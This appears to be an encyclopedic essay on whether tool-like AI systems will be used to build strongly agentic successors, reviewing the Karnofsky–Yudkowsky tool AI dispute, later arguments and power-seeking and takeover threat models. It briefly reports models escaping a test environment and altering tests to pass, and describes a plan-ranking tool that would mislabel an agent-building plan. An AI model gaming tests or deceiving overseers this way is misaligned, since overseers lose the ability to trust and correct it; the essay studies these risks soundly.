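# Weakly agentic AI systems used to build strongly agentic successors

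## Tools, agents and the claim that one will build the other

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. A tool AI answers, predicts or designs when someone asks it to, and leaves action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who pressed the contrast in a 2012 dispute about AI risk, had in mind software that works out an answer and displays it. The contrast matters because the best-known arguments for catastrophic risk from AI are about agents. In these arguments, a machine more capable than any person has goals that conflict with human ones, and it gathers resources and resists shutdown because both help with almost any goal. If the machine has no goals, the rest of the argument doesn't follow.

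Some people therefore expect less danger than those arguments suggest, since the first very capable systems may be tools. The usual reply, the deferral argument, is that this would only delay the danger, because very capable tools would speed up research, including AI research, and somebody would use them to build agents. Discussion tends to stop there because the reply sounds plausible, but it has several separate premises, and some have much better support than others.

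### Agency by degrees

Few real systems are purely tools or purely agents. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that increase it: how little the operator has to specify about the method, how directly the system affects the world without human intervention, how far it behaves as if it were designed for a measurable objective, and how far its decisions depend on one another over time. In the paper's example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include. The paper also distinguishes agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator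 but, by this account, have no agency because they affect only the product they are making.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems from 0 to 5 on a similar list of properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change, and in how consequential a setting), goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, gets 2, 2, 3 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 with a browser and other tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and setting its developers give it, so agency depends partly on a model's surroundings.

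A Waymo driverless car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2 on the same scales. It outranks Claude on autonomy and efficacy, but accounts of an AI takeover don't start with driverless cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their scales to help regulators match oversight to what a system can do. The deferral argument depends on somewhat different factors, and the table shows how they apply to four kinds of system.

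| | Route planner | Chatbot | Coding agent | Hypothetical long-term planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of plans | One route, which the driver carries out | One reply | Hours or days of work | Years |
| Stability of goals | Gone after the query | Lasts for the conversation at most | Lasts until the task ends | Survives changes of task and attempts to alter it |
| Source of the goal | Driver | User | User, though the system sets its own subgoals | The system itself, as training left it |
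| Initiative | None | Waits for a message | Starts when told, then picks its own steps | Starts projects unasked |
| Response to obstacles | Recalculates | Reports the problem or guesses | Tries other methods, some of them unwelcome | Works around them, people included |

The route planner compares an enormous number of routes and finds a better one than its user could, so in a narrow sense it plans very well, but it has nothing that would make the planning persist. A system is weakly agentic if its pursuit of outcomes is brief, supplied by its user or easily interrupted, and the coding agent still fits that definition. Only the system in the last column is strongly agentic, meaning that it pursues stable goals over long periods, plans for them and works around obstacles.

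### Grace's objection

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argued that superhuman systems might remain weakly agentic, and that the standard case for risk switches between two meanings of "goal-directed". In the dangerous sense, a system maximises a utility function U, which gives each outcome a fixed score. It always takes the action *a* with the highest expected score, the sum over outcomes of P(outcome given *a*) × U(outcome). Such a system has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which for many utility functions means nearly everything. In the useful sense, a system merely makes some outcome more likely across a range of circumstances. Customers will pay for that, but they may not pay for maximisation.

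Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so everything that exists, including people, is at best what Grace calls a pseudo-agent. Her spectrum of pseudo-agents runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. She imagines a machine near the thermostat's end, made from a huge number of if-then reflexes. It reliably tidies a house, but it would never look for a strange new way to do so, and nothing in it pushes it towards becoming a better maximiser.

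Her economic argument is that buyers may prefer systems of this kind. People want goal-directed systems because they can state an objective and leave the high-level strategy to the system. But if strong maximisers are hard to direct safely, they should also depart from what the user wants in smaller, everyday ways, which makes them less valuable as products. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Because some of the side effects fall on other people, she expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, though not obviously a very high degree of it.

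Two more of Grace's arguments bear on research in particular. The first is that seizing resources is only worthwhile for goals with a long horizon. Someone who cares only about the timed chess game in front of them should not stop to accumulate money for better chess training. The second is that an AI agent should be compared with a person equipped with the best tools, who may not be far behind. Agents have a smoother connection between their abilities, which matters most in brief, fast tasks. In a large one-off task, the delay of consulting a tool hardly matters, so Grace can picture a world in which tools do most advanced science.

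I find the reflex machine less persuasive as the objective gets harder, and any account of this debate has to deal with that.

Someone can write reflexes for a house in advance because a house is a familiar place. Nobody can do that for an objective that no one has yet reached, as in much of AI research, because reaching it means finding a new route. In one of the benign futures Grace sketches, most demand is for systems that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about, and "a few things at least as agentic as humans" make up a small part of the economy. Those few exceptions don't undermine a claim about the typical product, but they may be enough for the deferral argument.

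### The argument, premise by premise

Grace also doubts that incoherent systems would reliably reform themselves into maximisers. The deferral argument does not depend on that, because in it people do the converting:

1. The first transformative AI systems are tools.
2. These tools greatly speed up AI research.
3. Someone wants agents and can use the tools to build them.
4. Nothing stops this in time.
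5. The resulting agents carry the original risk.

If all five hold, tool-like first systems postpone the danger and do not remove it.

The failure of premise 1 would not be reassuring, because if the first transformative systems are strong agents, the danger begins with them rather than with their successors.

Premise 2 concerns AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the work of developing AI. It fails if progress is limited by something the tools do not provide, such as computing power for experiments or judgement about which experiments to run. The premise does not require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. Its failure would not make anyone safe, since people could go on building agents at the old pace.

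The wish for agents in premise 3 is easy to document. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, collects examples from 2025: Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting that agents would "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft devoting its developer conference to them, and two OpenAI researchers announcing that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. The site accompanies a book that warns of human extinction from AI, so it is not a neutral source, but these are the companies' own announcements. The ability to build strong agents with tools is less certain. Strong agents might need some insight that tools cannot supply, or the owners of the best tools might refuse to let anyone use them for this purpose.

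Laws, agreements between countries or technical safeguards could make premise 4 false, and the tools might help with all three. But these measures are difficult to apply to everyone. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, anyone with enough computing power can retrain it, and a ban has to cover all of them.

Premise 5 fails if the new agents are safe, either because their builders learned how to make them so or because agents are less inclined to seek power than people fear. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence, describes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument for the second possibility. Gallow considers an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires, and finds that it would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open later,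 but this tendency falls short of a drive to take over. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, would waste time by hoarding resources. The essay replies that developers will not pick goals at random but will give agents the sort of goals people have, for which power is often useful. That seems right to me, though it leaves open how strongly such agents would be inclined to seek power.

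The original case for risk relies on an agency premise, that advanced AI systems will be agents. Evidence that the first such systems are tools shows that the premise is false of those systems, but it is little evidence about the ones people build ten years later. Much confusion comes from treating this kind of delay as a refutation. The passivity of any particular chatbot doesn't refute the premise outright, because that requires a reason that will keep holding: strong agents will never be worth building, nobody will ever manage to build them, or some lasting arrangement will prevent it. Grace's point about what buyers want is at least a candidate for such a reason.

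Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 5 per cent chance that someone builds a dangerous agent. The chance that nobody has built one after twenty years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, and after fifty years it is about 8 per cent. Halving the yearly risk raises the fifty-year figure to 28 per cent, but the chance still approaches zero over a long enough period. The chance of avoiding such an agent indefinitely stays above zero only if the yearly risk keeps falling, fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people do with it. They could use the window, meaning the time between the arrival of tools that greatly speed up research and the first strongly agentic system from any builder, for safety research and new institutions or for building the agent.

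### How developers make a model, and where an earlier one can help

Whether premise 3 is realistic depends partly on how much engineering it takes to turn a tool into an agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of building a present-day system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives much the same sequence.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, mostly from the internet. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and adjust the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, so the resulting base model is close to a pure predictor. Developers can use an earlier model to filter the data or write more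 of it. According to the Singapore document, the way developers curate pretraining data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scored higher. This requires an environment, which is a simulated or real setting for the tasks, and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the attempts. In mathematics and coding, the grader can often simply check the answer. An earlier model can write the worked examples, invent the tasks and grade the attempts. It can also serve as a teacher through distillation, in which developers train a student model on its outputs. The safety report gives the example of DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek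 used that model's written-out reasoning to fine-tune other models, in one case for a reported $10,000 or so, excluding the cost of pretraining the student.

The last part is the scaffold, ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and instructions. The scaffold prompts the model for the next step towards a goal, carries out that step, feeds back the result and repeats. The combination behaves like an agent even if the model alone only answers questions. An earlier model can write this code too.

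Most of what makes a system an agent is therefore added after pretraining, which is the stage that needs the most computing power. The safety report adds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. Someone who has a very good predictor has done a large part of the work of building an agent, which supports the "can" in premise 3, at least for weak agents. This does not show whether the same methods, pushed further, would produce goals that stay stable for years.

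### Premise 1 in late 2026

The leading systems of late 2026 already work as agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, stays focused across millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and improves its work by consulting its own notes. In Anthropic's tests with the card game Slay the Spire, access to files saved between sessions improved the model's performance three times as much as it had improved that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Amazon, which sells access to Fable 5, advertises that it can work for days inside a scaffold, planning its approach and checking progress against the goal. Both companies profit from the model and may exaggerate its abilities, but customers would soon notice if it could work for only an hour.

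Premise 1 is therefore unlikely to be true if it means that the first transformative systems will have no agency, but it could still be true if it means that their agency will be weak. A system that works for three days on a task its user chose, and stops when the task is done or the user interrupts it, is weakly agentic in the sense above. The least reassuring evidence is about how systems handle obstacles. *If Anyone Builds It* cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by Anthropic's account sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests. Both are older models, and both were working on tasks that someone had set. But they worked around obstacles in ways the user would have forbidden, which is a mark of strong agency, even though they had few of the other marks.

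Reading premise 1 this way also changes premise 3. Developers can turn a tool into an agent without any single deliberate decision to do so if they keep lengthening the tasks and reducing the supervision, with each model helping to train the next.

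## The 2012 dispute over an AI modelled on Google Maps

Karnofsky drew his contrast between tools and agents while working out where donors should give their money. He had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and on 11 May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to learn how to build "Friendly AI", an enormously powerful agent whose goals would be good for people. Karnofsky thought such an agent would be extremely dangerous however carefully its builders checked the theory, and complained that the institute had ignored a safer option.

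Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model for a tool AI, in a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and try again. Karnofsky generalised this into two steps. A tool first calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. It then displays A to the user, along with the outcomes A would probably cause and the other actions that scored well. An agent performs the same calculation and then carries out A.

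On this view, all the intelligence is in the calculation, so a programmer can leave out the execution without making the system less intelligent. The tool has no instruction to make P large in the world. Karnofsky therefore thought it a category error to speak of the tool "wanting" anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He also distinguished it from an oracle in a box, an agent that its builders lock up and allow only to answer questions, because his tool had no motive to get out.

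Karnofsky also claimed that a general tool could help to solve the safety problem. People could inspect its reasoning without fearing that it was misleading them, and they could use it to test any goal they were thinking of giving to an agent. He thought this might make all the earlier theory of friendliness moot. His proposal thus already included the step from tools to agents, which he expected people to take carefully and with the tool's help.

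The deferral argument had come up a year earlier, in emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, granted that someone might build a pure predictor. But he called the arrangement unstable, because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the best next step towards a goal and then took it. The master program could also request improvements to the predictor's own code. He thought this was the more likely route to superintelligence, since it is easier to build such a program with the help of its early versions. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to seize power. He responded to the point about the master program by noting that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car, and that connecting the two was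 "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

### Whether the tool is safe

The institute's replies contain two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a powerful tool would itself be unsafe, and the second is that people will build agents whatever the merits of tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) is mostly about the first.

Yudkowsky began with the calculation, which Karnofsky had sketched as a loop over all possible actions. Even a route planner doesn't check every route, and no program could come close to checking every option for an open-ended problem, so it has to search selectively. The plan it finds then depends on both the scoring rule and which plans its search method generates easily, so a user who approves of the rule still doesn't know what sort of plan to expect. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's cube. Researchers took about thirty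 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position, and they did so by inventing new algorithms and running them on a cluster of computers. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

Yudkowsky also worried about the display step. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by hand that the protein will fold as predicted. After taking a dozen answers on faith, the users will ask for plans they can understand. The program then has to choose its words by their effect on the reader, which means it is optimising something about a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies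 that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky answered that the display could be a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. As a precise example, he proposed a program that would compute the best policy for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for acting on it. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts its sensory input using a vast range of arbitrary programs, and nobody knows what the contents of those programs refer to, so a simple procedure couldn't print a description of the world from them. He also observed that "what will this plan do?" means "what will it do that I care about?". A plan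 for freeing computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music, and a display that gave music no weight would leave that out.

Karnofsky replied that programmers solve this sort of problem all the time. He wouldn't understand the inner workings of Google Maps, but its suggestions are clear to him. This works because everyone knows in advance what matters about a route. For a new drug or a new AI design, the user may not know which consequence to ask about, and the music example is hard to answer. Yudkowsky's examples show that a safe display would be difficult to build, but they don't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. A person still has to act on the tool's bad advice, and might notice the problem before doing so.

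### Whether people will stop at tools

Karnofsky had called the tool "our default picture" of how general AI would work, since nearly all existing software could run that way. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that interacts with people. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers leave the human out whenever the drawbacks of human advice outweigh its benefits, which Yudkowsky thought was most of the time. He added that AI researchers were already more excited by self-driving cars than by better maps.

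Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, made the point about agents more bluntly in his own reply that July. He argued that there are incentives to build agents because they are powerful, and that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had never said that building tools would be enough, and that a team working on Friendly AI might well use tools in its research if it could do so safely.

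Karnofsky had anticipated this objection, which he called "race for power". He argued that someone who releases an agent to get ahead of rivals is ignoring ordinary caution and wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of friendliness either. The remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair criticism of the institute's research plan, but it doesn't answer the deferral argument. It accepts that people will want to build agents and relies entirely on stopping them, which is the fourth premise.

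The two claims need different evidence and remedies. A perfectly honest and transparent tool would refute Yudkowsky's worries about planning and display, but it would do nothing about Muehlhauser's seventh team and might make that team's work easier. If the tool itself is unsafe, even a perfectly enforced worldwide ban on agents would leave a serious danger.

### Gwern's case that agents win

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, tried to show that the pressure towards agents is stronger than either side had allowed. Part of the case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster:

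speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part takes up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so p = 0.5 for the machine. Making the machine ten times faster speeds up the whole system by 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the system's speed, since 1/0.5 = 2.

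Removing the overseer gains more speed as the machine gets faster. At first it only doubles the speed of decisions. Once the machine is ten times faster, each decision takes 0.55 of the original time with the overseer and 0.05 without, an elevenfold gain. With a machine a hundred times faster, the gain is 101-fold. A firm that sensibly kept its overseer in the first year may therefore be giving up far more speed a few years later, although nothing about the overseer has changed.

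People can also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting the other side's human mistakes, including misclicks.

How much all this matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. A person who spends an hour approving an experiment that then runs for a week adds about 0.6 per cent to the time, so a competitor would gain little by skipping the approval. Grace makes a similar point about large one-off tasks. Under Amdahl's law, human review slows AI research much only where the other steps have become fast. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may also slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to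 continue.

Gwern's more original argument is that agents will also be better at the thinking that tools are supposed to do, because learning well involves choosing what to do next. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine and for how long, which examples to train on, which new data to request, which experiment to run, and even the architecture of the next neural network. For each kind of choice, Gwern cites research in which systems that make it outperform systems that follow a fixed procedure.

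A standard toy problem shows how large the benefit can be. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and an unknown threshold separates one class from the other. A learner that receives labels for random points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the threshold to within ε. A learner that picks its own points can request the midpoint's label, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand.

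AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is Gwern's example on a larger scale. Training on records of human games made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions the records didn't contain.

These examples show that a purely passive learner is at a disadvantage. They are much weaker evidence about dangerous agency, because "action" here covers everything from a network's attention to part of a sentence to a robot's movements. The learner that halves the line has no lasting goals. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and a player can use the finished program to suggest moves. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit Gwern describes from weakly agentic systems, or from agents they confine to a simulation during training. This is harder for research that needs long sequences of experiments, each chosen based on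 the last, because the useful actions start to resemble long-term planning.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to communicate instead of acting, which makes it a tool. Tool policies are therefore a subset of agent policies, so on any score the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

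The proof is valid, but as Gwern notes, "at least as well" allows for the two being equal. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a real developer with a fixed budget may do worse by searching the larger set. Above all, the score measures performance but not risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool earns its owner 100, and an agent earns 120 but brings a 1 per cent chance of damage worth 5,000. The expected damage is 50, so the agent is worth 70 to the world as a whole, less than the tool. But if the owner would bear only a tenth of the damage, the agent is worth 115 to the owner, who will build it. The proof therefore can't show that agents are worth their risk, though it helps explain why some people will build them even when they aren't.

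### Barak's forklift

By 2023, large language models existed and the argument could be about real systems. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, published that year on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared these models to a forklift. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the driver and forklift together. A model trained to continue text could similarly supply intelligence to its user without having goals of its own.

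When someone then asked Barak about Gwern's essay, he replied that he didn't doubt that people would build agents or that agents would be useful. He argued that the bulk of their intelligence has to come from prediction on static data, because a model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a system such as GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, which a light "adapter" then turned into a chatbot.

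This seems right about 2023, and it counts against Gwern's expectation that tools would be the less intelligent systems. It is little reassurance about agents, though, because directing a powerful model may take only a small addition, as the steering is a small part of a forklift. An adapter that takes little compute to train could do the job of Tallinn's master program. Barak himself said the driver could be an AI made from the same model by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a suitable prompt. He did expect the number of agents to change. If many of them draw on the same predictor, competing agents are more likely than a single dominant machine, but he didn't claim that this would be safer.

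Post-training has also become a larger part of AI development since then. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, describes reasoning and agents as additions along the same branch of technology that began with the first GPT models. That fits Barak's picture of a predictor with something built on top, but the part on top is no longer a light adapter.

### The dispute from late 2026

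Karnofsky was right that very general systems would arrive first as programs that answered when asked, with no evident goals beyond the conversation. Most people in the dispute had not expected this, and *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) credits him with roughly foreseeing it. His separation of calculating from executing also survives in present-day agents, where a developer can still require human approval before the scaffold carries out the model's command.

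Karnofsky was wrong about how transparent the tool would be. In 2011 he expected people to need a fundamental understanding of intelligence before they could program it, and he pictured a tool that listed options with visible scores. Developers instead got general ability by training enormous networks that nobody fully understands, which is closer to the opacity that Yudkowsky feared. Karnofsky also misjudged the temptation to let such tools act on their own. Companies have connected route-planning software to cars, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers.

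Yudkowsky's record on the tool itself is mixed. He treated understanding ordinary human requests as one of the great unsolved parts of Karnofsky's design, but language models turned out to be good at it. A commenter on the 2023 post recalled an example from Nate Soares, of the same institute, in which a magic broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. The commenter thought a robot running on a language model would just fill the cauldron. Yudkowsky's worry about answers that sway the reader has held up better. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and Gwern notes that raters easily fall for text that is fluent and wrong. This training rewards whatever persuades the rater, a mild version of the problem with Yudkowsky's display step.

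Muehlhauser and Gwern were clearly right that people would not stop at tools. Muehlhauser's story was too optimistic, since it had six careful teams before the reckless one. In practice, the companies with the best tools were among the first to turn them into agents. Karnofsky had given up part of his position by 2016. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts were worried, but in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, he said he no longer believed that they had such a reason. By the time of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had joined Anthropic, which builds agents.

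His plan for the safety problem needed a period in which people had a general tool and used it to work out how to build a safe agent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by April 2023 the post comparing the predictions described people turning such models into agents as fast as they could. Those agents were weak, so these few months don't measure how long people will have before strong ones. But the leading developers started building agents without first using the tool to work out how to make them safe.

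## A question-answering system asked for a plan

A tool's advice could be to build an agent, a step that Karnofsky expected people to take carefully and with the tool's advice. Suppose that a cancer institute owns a question-answering system that has no goals and does nothing between questions. The director asks it for the best way to cure pancreatic cancer within ten years, given the institute's staff, laboratories and money. The system compares many plans and prints the one most likely to succeed: copy this software into an agent, give the agent the laboratories and the bank account, and leave it running until there is a cure.

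Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a capable tool would give this sort of answer for almost any goal. A realistic plan has to stay within the asker's resources, such as money, energy and influence, and the best plans get the most out of them. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be far more effective than the others. The best plan therefore has the AI pursue the goal directly, as an agent, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, despite the title.

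The recommendation may be hard to recognise. Armstrong mentions a complicated plan that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, and another that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. If the institute's staff did that, the tool would in effect run the institute.

A commenter objected that a system able to write such a plan is already an agent by definition. The reply was that the system might only be ranking plans by quality, as a tool does. For example, the institute might have three options, with invented chances of success: 3 per cent for funding more trials, 10 per cent for having the staff consult the system every day, and 40 per cent for running it as an agent. Sorting these options requires no more agency than sorting routes by length. The objection is partly right, though, because the system has to work out how an agent would cure the disease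 to estimate the 40 per cent, so much of the agent's intelligence exists before anyone builds the agent. That is why Tallinn thought a trivial master program would be enough.

Which plan the system prints depends on how it scores them. The discussion under Armstrong's post includes an example in which two versions of a plan both amount to "make me an agent and give me resources". One is labelled honestly, and the other is labelled as a plan to give everyone a hug and a pony. If the system scores plans by their chance of success once people have seen them, the honest version does worse, because somebody will probably object and stop it. At the institute, an honest label might cut the 40 per cent to 15 and a misleading one only to 38, so the system would print the misleading version without any intention to deceive. If it instead assumes that people will carry out whatever it prints, the label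 doesn't affect the score. Karnofsky had something like this second method in mind, but a request for "the best plan" doesn't specify which to use.

Another commenter thought people could avoid the problem by giving tools only limited tasks, as when they ask Google Maps for directions. The reply was that Google had already narrowed the search by hand, and that doing so safely is the hard part. Language models have since made this narrowing easier, because they can usually predict that the institute wouldn't give a program control of its bank account. But a recommendation to use an agent would be unsurprising in late 2026, when companies sell agents for research and some programs already output working agents instead of advice. A human consultant might well give the director the same recommendation.

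### Danger in the plan

In Armstrong's argument, the danger starts when the agent runs. Yudkowsky holds that an effective plan can be dangerous whatever produced it. He asks people to picture a mindless, malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. If its builders' deaths would lead to more paperclips, it may output something that kills them. The danger comes from which actions lead to which results, and the machine's lack of desires doesn't change that. He also doesn't think it helps if a person retypes a system's DNA sequences into an email to the laboratory instead of letting the system send them. He grants that a planner limited to hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer than an agent, but its owner could remove the difference by giving it the real situation as its hypothetical.

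*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, applies this to cancer. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing it, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans fail, and most of those that work involve gathering resources and pursuing the goal persistently. Few of these respect human values, which are complicated and take a lot of information to specify. Writing out the list involves no agent. The director could ask for 100 working plans and discard the harmful ones, but if only one working plan in a million is harmless (an invented figure), the chance that the 100 include a harmless one is about one in 10,000.

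In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would succeed in producing a fast computer emulation of a human brain, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that agents trying to achieve goals are exactly what he worries about. A commenter defended Bensinger by arguing that power is useful because of the nature of problems, not of agents. Ngo and the commenter can both be right. Power helps with hard problems whoever is solving them, but a plan does no harm until something selects it and someone or something carries it out.

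Quintin Pope objected that training a neural network doesn't resemble a random draw, that human plans don't look like random plans either, and that networks trained on human data acquire some human tendencies. This is a serious problem for Bensinger's picture. A chatbot asked for a way to cure cancer writes something like a grant proposal, because its training data contain many grant proposals and no successful plans for seizing the world's laboratories. This becomes less reassuring as requests go beyond anything people have managed to write.

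Ngo also asked why Wentworth's argument should apply to curing cancer. The same steps applied to "beat a chess grandmaster" lead to a false conclusion, since chess programs win without acquiring anything. Ngo guessed that the argument also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and granted for the sake of discussion that it works for taking over the galaxy. One reply was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo then asked why danger should begin at the difficulty of curing cancer and not at tasks twice or ten times as hard, and nobody had a principled answer. Isolation does at least distinguish the Riemann hypothesis from cancer, since a program can check a proof but a plan for curing cancer has to work on patients.

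### A predictor asked for a future paper

Pope's objection suggests that, if the plans people write are mostly safe, the institute could use a system that only predicts what people would write, and ask it for the work of people who have succeeded. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this idea at length. Much of its argument assumes that training has produced a genuine predictor with no hidden goals. A 2026 safety proof for a predictor called Scientist AI addresses the separate problem of whether training would do this.

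On this view, a prompt is evidence about a document that exists somewhere, and the model continues it with the text most likely to follow. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by writing that there was no single solution, as most real documents with that title would. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an announcement of a full solution. The director can likewise type the heading of a 2029 journal article that reports a cure for pancreatic cancer, instead of asking for a plan, and the model writes the rest.

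The problem is that the continuation depends on who would have written such an article. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to inferring who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely exceptional people, but by 2022 they were almost certainly programs. Similarly, the better the work a user asks for, the stronger the evidence that its author is an AI. Some future AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of people.

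Suppose that such systems write 1 per cent of the papers in the model's picture of 2029, and that each of their papers is 50 times as likely as anyone else's to contain the breakthrough. Bayes' rule gives their share of the breakthroughs:

P(misaligned author | breakthrough) = (0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34

Misaligned systems write only one paper in a hundred but about a third of the breakthroughs. If the predictor samples articles according to the probabilities it assigns, about a third of the director's articles will imitate papers by misaligned systems. Such an article could include software that the treatment supposedly needs, and the director would still end up with the agent, even though the predictor had ranked no plans and recommended nothing.

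This can happen even if nobody has built a misaligned superintelligence, since the model only has to assign some probability to one existing. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write. But an imitation can be only as cunning as the imitator, so the risk should grow with the predictor's own ability. Their evidence that models attribute text to AI authors is slight. An older version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it, though they note that its fine-tuning might explain this.

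It is also unclear how well the argument fits the systems of late 2026. It applies most directly to a base model. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether a model still behaves as a predictor after reinforcement learning, and developers now use much more of it. If the argument does apply, asking for future papers is safe only if misaligned systems were unlikely to appear anyway.

### Changing the question

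One remedy is to request less ambitious work. If misaligned systems are only 5 times as likely as other authors to produce the requested work, their share falls from 34 per cent to about 5 per cent. But the institute then gets only work that some plausible group of people could have done. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying a series of increasingly improbable prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since a request beyond the model's ability adds risk without improving the answer.

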